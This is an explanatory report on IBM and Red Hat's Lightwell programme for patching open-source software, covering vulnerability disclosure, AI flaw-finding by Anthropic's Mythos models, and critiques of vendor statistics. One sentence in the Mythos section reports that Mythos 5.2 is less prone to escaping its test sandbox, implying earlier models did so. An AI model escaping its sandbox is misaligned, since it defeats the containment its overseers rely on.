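# Project Lightwell: IBM and Red Hat's $5 billion plan to fix open-source software with AI

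## How flaws in open-source software are found, disclosed and fixed

Project Lightwell is a commercial programme for repairing open-source software. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced it on 28 May 2026 and committed $5 billion to it. The companies use AI models and more than 20,000 engineers (the figure on IBM's *Lightwell* product page) to find and fix flaws in code that other people wrote and gave away, and they sell the fixes by subscription. The announcement followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic that finds such flaws very quickly. But long before AI was used to find new flaws, companies were running software with known ones, many of which the original authors had already fixed.

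### What a bank's application contains

Open-source software is published with its source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The original project is called the upstream because code flows from it to everyone else. Its maintainers review changes and publish new releases, and many of them work unpaid. Tim Mackey of the software-auditing company Black Duck says in Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) that the vast majority of projects are maintained by teams of fewer than five people.

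Almost all commercial software builds on open-source software. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) examined 947 commercial codebases (the whole body of code behind a product) and found open source in 98% of them. The average codebase contained 1,180 open-source components.

A bank's developers choose only some of the components in its software. A developer who needs to handle web requests, for example, adds a framework, which becomes a direct dependency, meaning outside software that the program needs and that somebody chose. The framework needs other packages, perhaps one to read dates and one to write log files, and those need further packages. These are transitive dependencies, and the build tool downloads them automatically. Black Duck puts them at 64% of the components in a typical codebase, or about 750 of the 1,180 in the average application.

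Companies also tend to "pin" each dependency, which means specifying its exact release in a configuration file so that every build uses the same code. Pinning protects the bank from surprise changes, but it also means that a repaired release can be in the public repository for years without reaching the bank's software.

### Log4Shell, from private report to public fix

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. Maintainers, outside researchers and companies' security teams find vulnerabilities by reading code or by feeding a program malformed input until it misbehaves, and AI models now do this too.

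The best-known case in open source is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free Java library that records what a program is doing. If text it logged contained a certain kind of expression, Log4j would contact an internet address named in that expression and could load and run code from there. An attacker only had to get one line of text into a log, for instance by typing it into a login form.

Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j, on 24 November 2021. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes only when a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, the maintainer may never fix the flaw. Before publication, the flaw is under embargo, which means the limited group that knows about it has agreed to keep it secret for a period.

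The flaw also received a public identifier, CVE-2021-44228. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. Some software companies can issue these numbers. Red Hat says that when a flaw is reported in its own products, its staff work out what the flaw affects, assign the number, set an initial severity rating and notify the engineers. Red Hat rated Log4Shell Critical.

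Working attack code appeared in public on 9 December, the day before Apache released a repaired version, 2.15.0. The internet company Cloudflare later found traces of attacks from as early as 1 December. The repair was incomplete, and the maintainers published three further releases before the end of the month.

A public fix protects only those who install it. Before companies could install the Log4j fix, they had to find their copies of the software, many of which were transitive dependencies, installed because other packages needed them. In July 2022 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board said it expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

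Many companies could not tell whether they had Log4j. A company can check for a component by searching a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep an SBOM once it fully applies in December 2027. But the legal minimum covers only direct dependencies, so an SBOM that merely met it would have missed Log4j wherever another package had brought it in.

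Flaws that got less attention than Log4Shell also linger. Black Duck found that four old vulnerabilities in jQuery, a library for web pages, were each present in at least a quarter of the codebases it audited, although fixes had been available for years.

### Why companies do not simply upgrade

Some of this is surely negligence. Mackey thinks development teams choose a dependency once and then stop watching it. But upgrading also has drawbacks.

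New releases rarely contain only the security fix. They also bring breaking changes, such as a renamed function or a different output format, which stop the bank's own code from working until someone rewrites it. An upgrade to one package can also clash with the version that another package requires. The upgrade then needs regression tests, which check that everything that worked before still works. Black Duck lists all of these as reasons for delay, along with reluctance to disturb working software. In its audits, only 7% of components were at the latest version, and 41% were ten or more versions behind.

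Regulated companies may also be locked to a certified version of their systems, and a different version would need formal approval again. Andrew Brown, chief revenue officer at Red Hat, writes that this often makes upgrading impossible. He says a company that finds a flaw deep in a dependency can upgrade and risk breaking production, write its own patch and maintain a private copy of the package, or live with the risk. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs the Lightwell business at Red Hat, mentioned another option in RedMonk's *Securing Enterprise Open Source with Coalitions and Clearing Houses* (2026), which is to file a ticket with the upstream project and hope for a fix. Sometimes the project has nobody left to read the ticket. Black Duck found that 93% of codebases contained at least one component with no development activity for two years.

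Brown and Hellekson have an incentive to make these choices sound bad because they are selling the alternative, but Black Duck's auditors describe much the same choices for abandoned components.

The alternative is a backport, a fix rewritten to work in an older version. Suppose a bank has pinned version 2.4 of a library and the maintainers repair a flaw in version 3.1. An engineer adapts the repair to the code of 2.4 and leaves out everything else that changed between the two releases. The bank still has to test and install the repaired 2.4, but far less can go wrong because the library's functions should behave as they did before.

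Log4j 2.15.0 needed Java 8, so the maintainers themselves also published fixed releases of older versions for companies still on Java 7 and Java 6. Most small teams cannot do that for every old release still in use. Red Hat has long sold such maintenance for its own Linux products, and Lightwell extends the service to packages outside those products.

### Where Red Hat's figures come from

Red Hat makes the case for Lightwell with three numbers. They differ a good deal in quality.

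*Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* (Rudra, 2026) repeats the company's claim that a typical enterprise codebase carries more than 500 known vulnerabilities. IBM gives the number as 581, which is the mean in Black Duck's audits. "Typical" is the wrong word for it, because the median was 78, meaning half of the codebases had 78 or fewer. A small number of enormous applications raise the mean. The worst had 38,998 vulnerabilities, which alone adds about 41 to the mean across all 947 codebases.

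The mean of 581 also counts repeats. If a flawed copy of jQuery appears in ten places, Black Duck counts ten vulnerabilities. Counting each distinct flaw once lowers the mean to 237. A rise in the count does not always mean that software has become worse. The mean was 280 a year earlier, and part of the increase came from the Linux kernel team, which gained authority to issue its own CVEs in 2024. Kernel CVEs rose from 290 in 2023 to more than 3,500 the next year, which added hundreds of entries to some codebases without any change to their code. The sample is also not random, because companies commission these audits for mergers, regulatory compliance and internal risk reviews.

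Attackers use very few known flaws. Red Hat says that 11 of the more than 4,200 open-source vulnerabilities that affected its software in 2024, or 0.26%, were known to have been exploited anywhere.

In July 2026 Red Hat told customers that defenders had a 44-day head start on attackers in 2020 but were seven days behind by 2025. Red Hat's footnote leads to Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* estimated the mean time to exploit at minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026).

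An average number of days can be negative because the clock starts when the patch comes out. An attack 14 days after the patch counts as +14, and an attack 30 days before it counts as −30. Take three flaws, with first attacks 30 days before the patch, 5 days before it and 14 days after it:

(−30 − 5 + 14) / 3 = −7

The mean is −7 days, but defenders had two weeks to act on one of the three flaws. Log4Shell would count as −9 days, because attacks began on 1 December and the patch came out on 10 December.

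A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists, and an n-day is one they first use afterwards. Mandiant classed 97 of 138 exploited vulnerabilities from 2023 as zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the average time from patch to first exploitation at 63 days for 2018, −1 for 2024 and −7 for 2025, where a negative figure means that exploitation came before the patch. The dates behind such averages are rough because victims often do not disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, as CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* noted of the 2023 data.

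This average has little bearing on a Java library inside a bank. It covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 zero-days disclosed in 2025, a year with about 48,000 new CVEs. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often were in commercial products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Kutscher gives the minus-seven figure in a passage about routers and other network equipment.

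Sources also disagree about the cause. In *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits “Minus Seven Days”*, Vincent Danen, Red Hat's head of product security, told Willing (2026) that the spread of AI models was to blame. Kutscher, whose company produced the number, does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures.

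The figure is a weak argument for faster patching in any case. If the attack comes a week before the patch, installing the patch on the day of its release will not stop it. Danen said "that patch almost doesn't matter, it's everything else", meaning firewalls, access controls and other layers that slow an intruder down. A quick patch does protect companies that attackers have not reached yet, but finding flaws before attackers do would help more.

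The last of the three numbers is the most relevant to what Lightwell sells, but it has the weakest support. Hellekson told RedMonk that half of critical vulnerabilities in the average enterprise are still unpatched after a year. He named no study, and the figure has not been traced to one. The closest sourced figure is lower and measures something different. Red Hat, citing the security company Edgescan, says that large organisations leave 37% of the vulnerabilities discovered in a year unpatched, whatever their severity, and that the average repair takes 55 days.

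Other evidence also suggests that organisations are slow to apply patches, though much of it again comes from companies that sell security products. TuxCare, which sells patching services, surveyed software engineers, system administrators and security analysts. Of the organisations that had suffered an incident involving open-source software, 61.4% said a patch was already available at the time, according to Security Today's *Unapplied Patches Drive Majority of Open Source Breaches* (2026). It seems safe to believe that long delays are common, but not that the "half after a year" figure is right. Cyber Magazine (2026) reports that complex companies take 40 to 90 days to test and deploy a fix. An embargo usually lasts a couple of weeks, so a company at that pace would still be testing its fix when the flaw became public, even if it had received the fix on the first day.

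## Claude Mythos Preview, the AI model IBM named as the trigger

The backlog of unpatched software was already years old when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model, on 7 April 2026. Mythos quickly added newly discovered flaws to it. The model can read source code, find vulnerabilities and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes this skill at security work to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning.

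Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both by the launch.

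### Who could use it

Attackers could use the same skills, so Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Instead, it gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 partners at launch included Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, a bank that later became an early adopter of Lightwell. IBM was not one of the 11, but it may have been among the more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic gave access to without naming them on the launch page. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j.

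On 2 June 2026, five days after the Lightwell announcement, Anthropic widened access by extending the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

By August, Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5. The public could already use the same model as Claude Fable 5, which blocked security work that might also help attackers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plans could now have Mythos 5 scan their own code. In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access for vetted security professionals. It released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that the model was better at finding vulnerabilities and less prone to escape from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment used for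 testing (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

### What "nearly 3,900" counts

When it announced Lightwell, Red Hat wrote that Mythos had "identified nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities" in open-source software. Anthropic's figure was a projection, and reviewers had confirmed less than a third of that number at the time.

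It comes from Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The software that steers the model has it map a project's code, start further AI agents to scan that code, sort what they find and write reports. The scans produced 23,019 candidates, of which Mythos rated 6,202 as high or critical. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" before review, so it is only a suspected vulnerability.

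Then people checked the results. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, tried to reproduce each flaw and judged its severity afresh. By 22 May they had worked through 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical. Anthropic applied the second rate to the whole pile:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, and Anthropic expected them to find about 2,800 more among the 4,450 candidates they had not yet checked.

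That is a reasonable estimate if the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones. It would be too high if the reviewers had started with the most convincing cases, and Anthropic's update did not explain how they chose. The severity of the findings is also open to dispute. In September the security company VulnCheck looked at findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

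Some of the confirmed flaws were serious. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and could have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

According to the same update, Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic withheld most of the details to protect users who did not have patches yet, so outsiders could not check that number.

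### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

The number of patches matters more than the number of flaws to a business that sells fixes. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, it had sent 1,596 reports to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to Coopersmith's (2026) *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list.

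Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Its policy normally allows 90 days before publication, and most of the reports were recent. Some projects fix flaws without a public notice, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the lack of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each finding's written description. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the hash. This only partly answers Schneier's objection, because a hash cannot show that a flaw is real.

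Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of the totals, which it updated on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic credited the May candidates to Mythos Preview, while the November count covers all its Claude models. Anthropic had also stopped counting many reports that turned out to duplicate its other findings.

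The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, but the first of Anthropic's three reasons no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. The real share of open flaws could be somewhat lower, since some of the 1,596 may have been duplicates and Anthropic may still be missing quiet fixes.

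Checking the candidates is slow too, and outside firms have reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966. They judged 94.2% of those real, but that rate includes flaws that were already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without an outside firm's review, and some may be false alarms. Garrity cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl. Of five findings that Mythos reported in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

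Garrity gives the harshest count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and called this a "staggering failure" against 37,966 candidates. That is the wrong comparison, because most of the candidates have never reached a maintainer. A fairer complaint is that the ledger shows 217 fixes while the dashboard shows 629, a gap Anthropic does not explain in its dashboard notes. The ledger may lag behind the dashboard. Garrity counted 15 new fixes in the ledger since September, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period.

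Garrity also found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs he credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. That share is small, but higher than Red Hat's 2024 figure of 0.26%.

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic says they used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers. Anthropic says this is because these companies can change their own code directly, whereas an open-source fix usually has to go through a volunteer and a private disclosure process. This is probably the best evidence in Anthropic's reports for Lightwell's idea of paying engineers to write fixes, but it doesn't show how well IBM's engineers will do with code that other people wrote.

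### What Arvind Krishna said

When IBM announced Lightwell, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told CNBC that "Mythos was the critical triggering factor on this", according to telecomlive's *IBM invests $5 billion to protect open-source software from AI threats*.

Krishna also said in Axios' *IBM launches $5 billion AI push to combat cyber threats* that there had been many conversations with "very senior levels" of the US government since Mythos came out. IBM had proposed something like Lightwell as one possible response, and he believed some people in government wanted the private sector to step up. He named no officials, and by his account the proposal came from IBM, so his remarks are not evidence that the government asked for Lightwell or endorsed it. The White House had withdrawn an executive order on AI the week before, after internal disagreements about cybersecurity and regulation.

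In June, he was less enthusiastic about the model itself. He said on Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI* that, "at least in our case", Mythos had found nothing that other models "didn't and couldn't find". He said IBM's tens of thousands of expert users could already do this work with older models. But he called Mythos "way easier to use", and said that somebody with average skills could now do what used to take an expert.

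Krishna was talking only about finding flaws, and about IBM's own experience. His remark is sometimes paraphrased more broadly, as saying that Mythos is no more capable than other models. Outside tests suggest that Mythos was a real advance, especially in attacking. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from Epoch AI, treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills, and calls Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

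Some evidence also goes against Krishna's view on finding flaws. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for all of the difference. IBM's experts could well get more out of an older model than most users do.

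### Was Mythos really the trigger?

The timing fits. IBM announced Lightwell 51 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and six days after the progress report that Red Hat cites.

But Red Hat had started some of this work before Mythos. Hellekson told RedMonk that the company was already setting up automated scanning for its own products and that the number of vulnerabilities was already rising. According to RedMonk, which counts Red Hat among its clients, Hellekson and its analyst James Governor agree that Mythos "mostly revealed how bad things already were". Log4Shell and the old jQuery flaws also suggest that the problems predate Mythos.

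Krishna's longer answer on Masters of Scale adds that the models that find flaws can also understand and write code, which led IBM to ask whether it could use them to fix open-source software as well. He said that without current AI tools, IBM could not have promised customers a well-made patch for whatever open-source package they brought, even with so many engineers. He also said this ability did not come from Mythos alone.

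Mythos may have mattered most for its effect on IBM's customers. In July Krishna said a few large deals tied to IBM's mainframes had slipped because customers were rethinking their security spending. "Mythos is making people pause", he said, according to Webull's *IBM CEO Says Customers Put Large Capex Deals on Hold*. Krishna had an obvious reason to point to outside causes, because he was explaining a weak quarter. His early warning about the quarter sent IBM's shares down more than 25%, as Millward (2026) reported in *IBM CEO’s Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle*. Millward gives another cause, that customers were buying data-centre components before prices rose further.

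Still, a bank that is rethinking its security spending is a good prospect for a service like Lightwell. Calling Claude Mythos Preview the trigger seems fair as an explanation of why IBM acted in May 2026, but not of why companies needed the service or where all of the technology came from.

### IBM's use of other companies' models

Krishna told the New York audience that IBM is "not a foundation model provider", meaning it does not compete to build large general-purpose models like Mythos. He expects these models to become commodities within a few years, with customers able to switch easily between them.

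IBM has since worked with more than one AI supplier. At the launch, Red Hat said that Lightwell drew on lessons from Project Glasswing and from OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a similar initiative, but it did not say which models Lightwell would run on. In June IBM began using OpenAI's models through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and in November it added Mythos to its Concert Protect product.

In August, Anthropic described how partners' products can use Mythos, though it did not mention IBM. Each product runs the model in the background for one defined task, and the customer receives only the result, such as a list of suggested patches. Customers never instruct the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit.

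## The May 2026 announcement and the products that followed

IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell on 28 May 2026 as a $5 billion plan involving more than 20,000 engineers. Nothing was on general sale yet, and the first product came out six weeks later.

The plan centred on a "clearinghouse", a term from finance for an intermediary between the two sides of a trade. Red Hat described Lightwell as a similar intermediary for software flaws. A company that finds a vulnerability in open-source code it uses can report it privately. IBM and Red Hat then prepare and test a fix, supply it to paying subscribers, and offer it to the upstream project.

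### Software that Red Hat does not sell

Red Hat had mostly maintained the open-source components inside its own platforms. Lightwell extends that work to independent libraries, AI frameworks, language-specific development tools, and data-streaming systems such as Apache Kafka.

Krishna explained the reasoning to investors on IBM's earnings call of 22 July, which Statementdog's *International Business Machines Corporation (IBM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) transcribes. He said open-source projects are good at fixing the latest version of their software and perhaps the one before it, but they move on about every six months. Companies tend to run a useful application for seven to ten years. IBM had looked at this gap before, but covering it would have taken "an army of people", with experts in each package, and Krishna said the economic return was unclear. He thinks AI models can now do much of the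 experts' work.

As evidence of demand for such a service, the May announcement also cited the statistic that more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies rely on open-source software. Red Hat's footnote cites Worldmetrics, a website that collects statistics from other sources. The claim is probably true, since Black Duck found open source in 98% of the codebases it audited, but it is very weak evidence of how many of those companies would pay someone else to repair the software.

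### Eleven early adopters, all in finance

Red Hat named eleven organisations that had begun working with it on Lightwell. Nine are banks: Bank of America, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada, State Street and Wells Fargo. The other two, Mastercard and Visa, run payment networks.

Finance was an obvious place for IBM to start because large banks keep old applications running for a long time and many already buy from IBM. The company says its mainframes handle over 70% of the world's transactions by value.

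The eleven's role is less clear. Red Hat wrote of "initial deployments" that would shape how Lightwell finds and fixes flaws, which suggests that at least some were trying it out. But the announcement quoted only Krishna, and no bank described its own experience there. In July, the companies wrote of "design partners" in finance, which usually means customers who test an early version and tell the maker what to change. Neither term shows that any bank was paying for Lightwell.

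Krishna told Axios in May that he expected Lightwell to expand beyond finance within days or weeks. On the July call, he named the same eleven early adopters as before, followed by "and more".

### How much of the $5 billion is new money?

Red Hat did not say how long the companies would take to spend the $5 billion or how they would divide it. Five days later, IBM (2026) was more specific about another pledge. It said it would invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years, including research and development, capital expenditure, manufacturing, partnerships and acquisitions.

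In *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* on 14 July, Krishna (2026) described the quantum computing and Lightwell plans, one directly after the other. He again gave the spending period and categories for quantum computing, but gave neither for Lightwell. IBM does not appear to have published a breakdown for Lightwell since.

The most useful detail comes from Axios, which reported that part of the money would go toward the engineers. All of them already worked for IBM, and they would be dedicated to the project full-time. Dividing one headline number by the other gives:

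$5,000,000,000 / 20,000 = $250,000 per engineer

IBM has not disclosed what the team costs, and its engineers are spread around the world. If each one costs $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, 20,000 engineers would cost $2 billion a year and use up the $5 billion pledge in two and a half years, with nothing left for AI models or computing power. If IBM meant to spend the money over five years, as it did for quantum computing, the pledge comes to $50,000 per engineer per year, which wages alone could exceed.

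So a large part of the $5 billion may be wages that IBM would have paid anyway. The exact amount is unclear because Axios did not say what share goes to the engineers, and the team may reach its full size only gradually. IBM might also hire people to fill the engineers' old jobs, which would make more of the spending new.

IBM's financial forecasts also suggest that it did not plan much extra spending in 2026. It began the year expecting its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, to rise by about $1 billion. In July, two months after the pledge, it kept that forecast despite disappointing sales. James Kavanaugh, the chief financial officer, named taxes, capital expenditure and interest, but not Lightwell, as the main things holding cash flow back. This is weak evidence, because IBM was cutting costs elsewhere and may plan to spend most of the money in later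 years.

James Governor of RedMonk saw "a bit of the old playbook" in the announcement. He recalled that IBM used to announce billion-dollar investments, in Linux for example, to tell the market what it considered strategically important. He added that the Lightwell news boosted IBM's share price.

An engineer IBM has reassigned can repair a flawed library as well as a new hire could, so it makes little difference to a bank using that library whether the money is new. But it would be a mistake to count the full $5 billion as additional funding for open-source software.

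### What the 20,000 engineers are for

In May, Red Hat contrasted Lightwell with technology companies that were using AI to cut technical staff. With AI assistance, its engineers would help maintain upstream projects, sort through reported vulnerabilities and develop patches.

By July, the companies were placing more emphasis on the AI. They now said the engineers were there "to oversee and scale" an automated system for fixing flaws. On the earnings call, Krishna called this system "kind of a factory" that uses AI models to patch open-source software, "even when it is not one that we have human expertise in". IBM also tests the patches.

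Both descriptions can be true, since engineers can supervise an automated system and still write difficult patches themselves. But if the AI does most of the routine work, the size of the team is a poor predictor of how many fixes Lightwell can produce. IBM does not seem to have reported how many of the 20,000 engineers have started work, or how they divide their time.

In May, Krishna told Axios that IBM has "probably 100 times more knowledge" than anyone else about securing open-source software. He did not say how he had measured this, and there is no obvious way to do so.

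The "100 times" claim is best treated as salesmanship, although IBM does have unusual experience. Red Hat has spent decades maintaining open-source software for companies, and IBM says it uses more than 62,000 open-source packages and has deep expertise in over 10,000 of them. It does not claim deep expertise in the rest, about five in every six. The maintainers of a small library almost certainly know its code better than IBM does, and Google and other large technology companies also employ specialists in securing open source. It is more believable that few companies have as much practice as Red Hat in repairing old versions for paying customers.

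### Two subscriptions go on sale in July

On 26 June, before the launch, IBM (2026) announced that the consulting firm Deloitte would join as an "integration collaborator". Deloitte would help customers install the service and bring its own services for managing cyber risk.

The programme launched commercially on 8 July under the shorter name Lightwell. IBM (2026) offered two subscriptions, Lightwell Network and Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier.

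The Network gives customers access to a catalogue of repaired packages, which opened with more than 6,500 for Java, Python and other languages. Customers receive ready-to-run files, the source code and an SBOM for each package. The files carry a digital signature, so customers can check that they came from the supplier and that nobody has altered them.

The Clearinghouse lets customers request particular repairs. The bank that has pinned version 2.4 of a library can use the Network to install a repaired 2.4 if the catalogue has one. If the bank finds a flaw in 2.4, it can report it through the Clearinghouse and request a fix for that version while the flaw is still under embargo. The companies also promised that members in the same industry could coordinate their response to threats.

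The Clearinghouse therefore handles much more sensitive information, including unpublished flaws in software that banks are running. At first it was open only to financial companies that met IBM and Red Hat's conditions. IBM and Red Hat said each industry needed its own legal and disclosure arrangements, and that they planned to add government, healthcare and telecommunications later.

| | Lightwell Network | Lightwell Clearinghouse |
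|---|---|---|
| Main service | A catalogue of repaired packages | Repairs that the customer requests |
| Can customers submit flaws under embargo? | Not part of the offer | Yes |
| Who could buy it on 8 July 2026 | Enterprises in any industry | Qualified financial companies |
| Who could buy it from 6 October 2026 | Enterprises in any industry | Enterprises in any industry |

Two weeks after the launch, Krishna told investors that the catalogue had more than 7,500 "package versions". The increase from 6,500 at launch doesn't necessarily mean that IBM and Red Hat had repaired another 1,000 packages. Fixing one library in four old releases could count as four package versions, and IBM did not explain whether the original 6,500 were also package versions. Krishna also said that the packages had been "remediated or validated", so some may be versions that IBM checked and did not need to change.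 The size of the catalogue is therefore not a count of vulnerabilities fixed.

The catalogue is also small compared with the companies' stated goal. At the launch, they expected it to grow rapidly "from thousands to millions" of packages, but they gave no date for reaching the first million.

### Wider access from August to December

On 4 August, IBM (2026) offered Lightwell's library of fixes free to more than 185 research universities and 100 large non-governmental organisations and think tanks.

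The bigger change came on 6 October, when IBM made the Clearinghouse generally available to enterprise customers and dropped "Premier" from its name (IBM, 2026). *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) also reported that it was now open to all customers. In the same announcement, the companies published their first large set of newly found flaws, all in Java libraries.

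In October, IBM and Red Hat opened the Clearinghouse to every group of industries at once, rather than one after another as planned in July. Customers could now submit either a known vulnerability or a whole dependency that they wanted the companies to examine first. The companies said embargo protections would continue, but they did not explain what had happened to the separate legal arrangements for each industry. A hospital can evidently now ask for a fix, but it is unclear whether it also gets the coordination with others in its industry that the companies promised to banks.

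Krishna's forecast that Lightwell would move beyond finance in days or weeks was therefore about half right. The Network was on sale to other industries 41 days after he made it, but the Clearinghouse, the centre of the original plan, took 131 days.

On 1 December, IBM and Red Hat began selling the Network through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software. They sell it by private offer, agreeing a price and terms with each customer. The main benefit is easier purchasing. Many large companies have promised to spend a certain amount with Amazon's cloud business, and eligible customers can count a Lightwell subscription towards that total if their contract allows it. The offer covers only the Network, so a company that wants to submit flaws itself has to buy the Clearinghouse another way.

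## How the Clearinghouse handles one reported flaw

IBM and Red Hat do not appear to have published a full account of a real Clearinghouse case, so this example is invented. A bank has pinned its software to version 2.4 of a free Java library that unpacks compressed files. The bank's scanner finds an unreported flaw in the library. A specially made archive can make the library write a file outside the intended folder, perhaps over one of the bank's own programs. Four other Clearinghouse members also use version 2.4, and the current release, 3.1, still has the flaw.

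Poireault lists seven steps. The customer reports the flaw. Red Hat triages it, writes a patch, coordinates with the upstream project, builds the package and signs it. The customer then deploys the package.

### The seven steps

The bank's security team starts the process. According to RedMonk, members scan their own dependencies and sort the results before they submit anything. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in July that the early customers were bringing in "no shortage" of flaws they had found.

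In its general instructions for reporting a vulnerability, Red Hat asks for the affected version, the environment, the steps to reproduce the flaw, how an attacker could use it and the likely damage. If the Clearinghouse asks for the same, the bank would send a description of its setup and probably a sample archive that triggers the flaw. That sample is most of an exploit, so the report is dangerous as soon as the bank writes it. IBM and Red Hat could also reject the request immediately, because they accept requests only within an "approved scope" and this library may be outside it.

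In the second step, triage, Red Hat decides whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it affects version 2.4. Duffy says AI agents, programs that carry out a task with little supervision, do much of the routine work and pass the tricky cases to human specialists. An agent can easily misjudge the context, because the library's source code doesn't show how other programs use it. If a program only unpacks archives the bank made itself, an outsider may have no way to exploit the flaw. Duffy wants projects to write down their "trust boundaries", meaning which inputs may come from strangers, so that scanners raise fewer false alarms.

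The third step is to write a patch. The upstream project has no fix to copy, so Red Hat's engineers must use AI tools to write one that fits version 2.4. A poor patch could leave part of the flaw unfixed, as the first Log4j patch did.

Next, Red Hat checks that the fix is technically acceptable to the upstream project. This is probably the step where the most can go wrong, because Red Hat doesn't control the project's maintainers, and they may not answer. Josh Bressers, who hosts the podcast, said the curl project was taking no security reports in July because its maintainers were burnt out. Some projects also have no private way to discuss a flaw. Hellekson told RedMonk that anyone who files a ticket upstream has to hope that an embargo system exists and that it holds.

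The maintainers may also want a different repair. Bressers, who used to work on security at Red Hat, recalled sending upstream projects the patch he thought was correct and hearing that it was the wrong way to fix the problem. If the bank has already installed Red Hat's version, it is running a fork, a copy of the library that differs from the original. Duffy said forks carry their own risks and that Red Hat tries to keep as few as possible.

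Red Hat then builds the package on its own systems, turning the repaired source code into a file the bank can run. Those systems need very good protection, since an intruder could slip code into a file that all five banks trust.

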